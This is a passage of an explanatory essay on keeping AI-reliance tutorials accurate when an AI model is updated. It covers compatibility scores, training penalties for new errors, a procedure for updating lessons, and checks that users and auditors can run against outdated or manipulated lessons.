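Bansal and colleagues borrow the idea of backward compatibility from software engineering, where an update is compatible if older programs still work with it. An AI update is fully compatible with one person's mental model if the new version is right on every case where she trusts the AI and the old version was right. Developers rarely know each user's mental model, so the researchers also define a score that covers all cases:

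compatibility score = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

The update that only improves type B can score 1, because it does not have to introduce new errors. The update that also harms type C turns at least 165 of the original 1,600 right answers into wrong ones, so its score is at most 1,435/1,600, or about 0.90.

A score of 0.90 is less reassuring than it may sound, because scores are usually high when both versions are accurate. The paper states that the score is 0 if all the errors are new, but it is 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right. If all of Marvin's errors were new, the score would still be 65/80, or 0.81. If the two versions' errors were unrelated, the score would on average equal the new version's accuracy, so that accuracy is a better benchmark than zero.

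The score also accounts only for new overreliance on the AI, not new underreliance. An update that only improves the AI on type B can be perfectly compatible and still make the tutorial's advice to ignore the AI there wrong.

Bansal and colleagues measured compatibility in three prediction tasks. They trained an old version of each model on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs. The accuracy measure is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

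| Task | Model | Old version | New version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Unpaid loans | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Unpaid loans | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Deaths in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Deaths in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

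All the new versions ranked cases better, but one of them was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version got right. This may be partly because compatibility, unlike the ranking measure, depends on the cutoff each version uses to separate "yes" from "no". The old version was also unusually weak because it was trained on only 200 examples, so updates to a mature system might change less.

To make updates more compatible, the researchers added a penalty for new errors during training:

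total loss = ordinary loss + λ × (ordinary loss on cases the old version got right)

λ sets how much extra the training penalizes an error on a case the old version got right. At 0 the training ignores the old version, and at 1 such an error counts double. As the researchers raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further reduced accuracy noticeably more. Two other penalties, which made the new version imitate the old one's confidence, worked less well because the old version was less accurate and its confidence less reliable.

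*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by training updates for particular groups of users. One variant improved the trade-off by 71.9% for one group but worsened it by 20.7% for another.

A tutorial could make this kind of training more useful, because the developer knows which cases people have been taught to leave to the AI and could penalise new errors on those cases most heavily. Someone who pays for access to a chatbot can't retrain it, but she can calculate the score before switching to a new version.

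### A maintenance procedure

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* recommends rerunning the analysis of an AI's errors on each updated model and releasing new descriptions with it. For a tutorial, this could work as follows:

1. Record the exact version of the AI in every lesson. If the provider can change it without notice, give it the same small set of cases regularly and look for changes in its answers.
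2. Run the new version on the old test cases and on some fresh ones. The developer may have used the old cases to fix the AI, so good results on those alone could be misleading.
3. Calculate the new version's accuracy in each taught region.
4. Search all the cases again for new regions, and look closely at those that only the old version got right.
5. Keep, rewrite or retire each lesson.
6. Tell trained users what changed.
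7. Check a random sample of cases from work, including those outside every region.

Much of the updating takes less work than making the first tutorial. The designer can reuse the right answers and, unless people's skills have changed, the records of how they answer without the AI. The main thing the designer still needs is the new version's answers.

The data on prior reliance go out of date, because trained people now start from the old lessons. If the update only improves type B, a lesson to use the AI on type B adds 100 right answers among people who learned to ignore the AI there, but none among newcomers who always defer to it. Existing users and newcomers may therefore need different lessons. Deleting the old lesson is enough for newcomers, but existing users will still remember it.

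To decide what to do with a lesson, the designer compares the AI's new accuracy in the region with people's own. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI used to be right 35% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 40%, she only has to update the figure in the lesson. If it rises to 90%, she has to reverse the advice. If it rises to about 70%, the lesson no longer matters much and she can retire it. She needs enough cases from the region to tell these situations apart. With 50 cases, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

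Checking cases outside every region matters because the tutorial gives no advice there, and people's usual habits may suit the old version better than the new one. A random sample can reveal a large new weakness. In a sample of 100 cases from work, about 15 would be type C, and the AI would get about nine of them wrong, compared with about one before the update. A weakness in a much smaller region could easily go unnoticed.

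Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining users is always practical, because developers may release updates often, each update may change many things, and the changes may be impossible to summarise in terms people understand. Automatic descriptions have improved since 2019, but they still make the errors described earlier, so someone has to check them. A tutorial also has to be useful enough to justify the time it takes before the next update makes it out of date. If updates come too often for that, the designer could use more compatible versions, delay some updates, or teach only the regions that have stayed the same over several versions. Some developers already limit updates for fear of causing new failures, according to research that Cabrera and colleagues cite.

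### Telling trained users what changed

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways of showing people how an update changes an AI. The 280 participants watched a software agent move around a grid, collect coloured balls and avoid lava. They corrected its moves, and the system then proposed an updated agent. This happened five times, and participants knew that updates could make the agent worse.

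Three groups saw the old and new agents side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the grid where its members had given corrections, another on a random grid, and the third on the grid where the two agents' scores differed most. A fourth group was told only that the agent had been updated, and could not choose.

When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw the grid with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for those who saw the original grid. The second group was better at judging whether the agent had improved on the original grid, but could infer little from that about the other grids. The two groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw (4.90 and 4.98 out of 7), which is another reason not to judge a lesson by how much people like it.

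This suggests that a tutorial should show people cases where the two versions give different answers. After the update to type B, a trained user could see a case that the old version got wrong and the new one gets right, together with the new accuracy figure. The figure matters because an example chosen for its contrast can make a change look larger than it is. But the evidence is indirect, because Solomon and colleagues asked people which agent was better overall, while a tutorial has to teach where the new version is better and where it is worse. Their study also used a simple game and no experts.

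### Wrong and manipulated lessons

Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge in the 2023 paper that inaccurate recommendations could lower performance and would need safeguards. For example, if the advice in a tutorial about the original AI were reversed, so that people used the AI on type B and ignored it on type A, they would get 1,050 + 175 = 1,225 cases right, or 61.25%, which is worse than either the people or the AI alone.

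Such a mistake could also be deliberate. In the 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues warn about faked predictions. These could teach workers any pattern of reliance, including too little, so a competitor might use them to invent a weakness in the AI. The researchers believe their method can give an unbiased overview if nobody manipulates the data, but genuine data from an old version of the AI can mislead people just as badly.

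Neither paper sets out checks for users or auditors, but several are fairly simple. A user can compare the version named in the lesson with the one she is using. She can also give the AI the teaching examples and see whether its answers match those in the lesson. A chatbot's answers may vary, so one mismatch proves little, but many suggest that the lesson is outdated or false.

Real examples can still be unrepresentative, so she should also test the AI on new cases that fit the description. If the lesson's stated accuracy is 90% and the AI gets only 14 of 20 new cases right, that figure is doubtful, because an AI that was 90% accurate would score that low only about 1% of the time. She has to choose the cases before seeing the AI's answers and know the right answers from another source.

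An auditor can ask for more:

- the AI's answer to every test case, including those the designer left out of the lessons
- the number of cases behind each accuracy figure, and how the designer collected them
- results on cases that played no part in finding the regions
- a list of the lessons that changed after each update, with the reasons

The full set of answers can reveal a large error region that the tutorial omits. The auditor should also add her own cases, since a seller could leave the AI's worst cases out of the test set.
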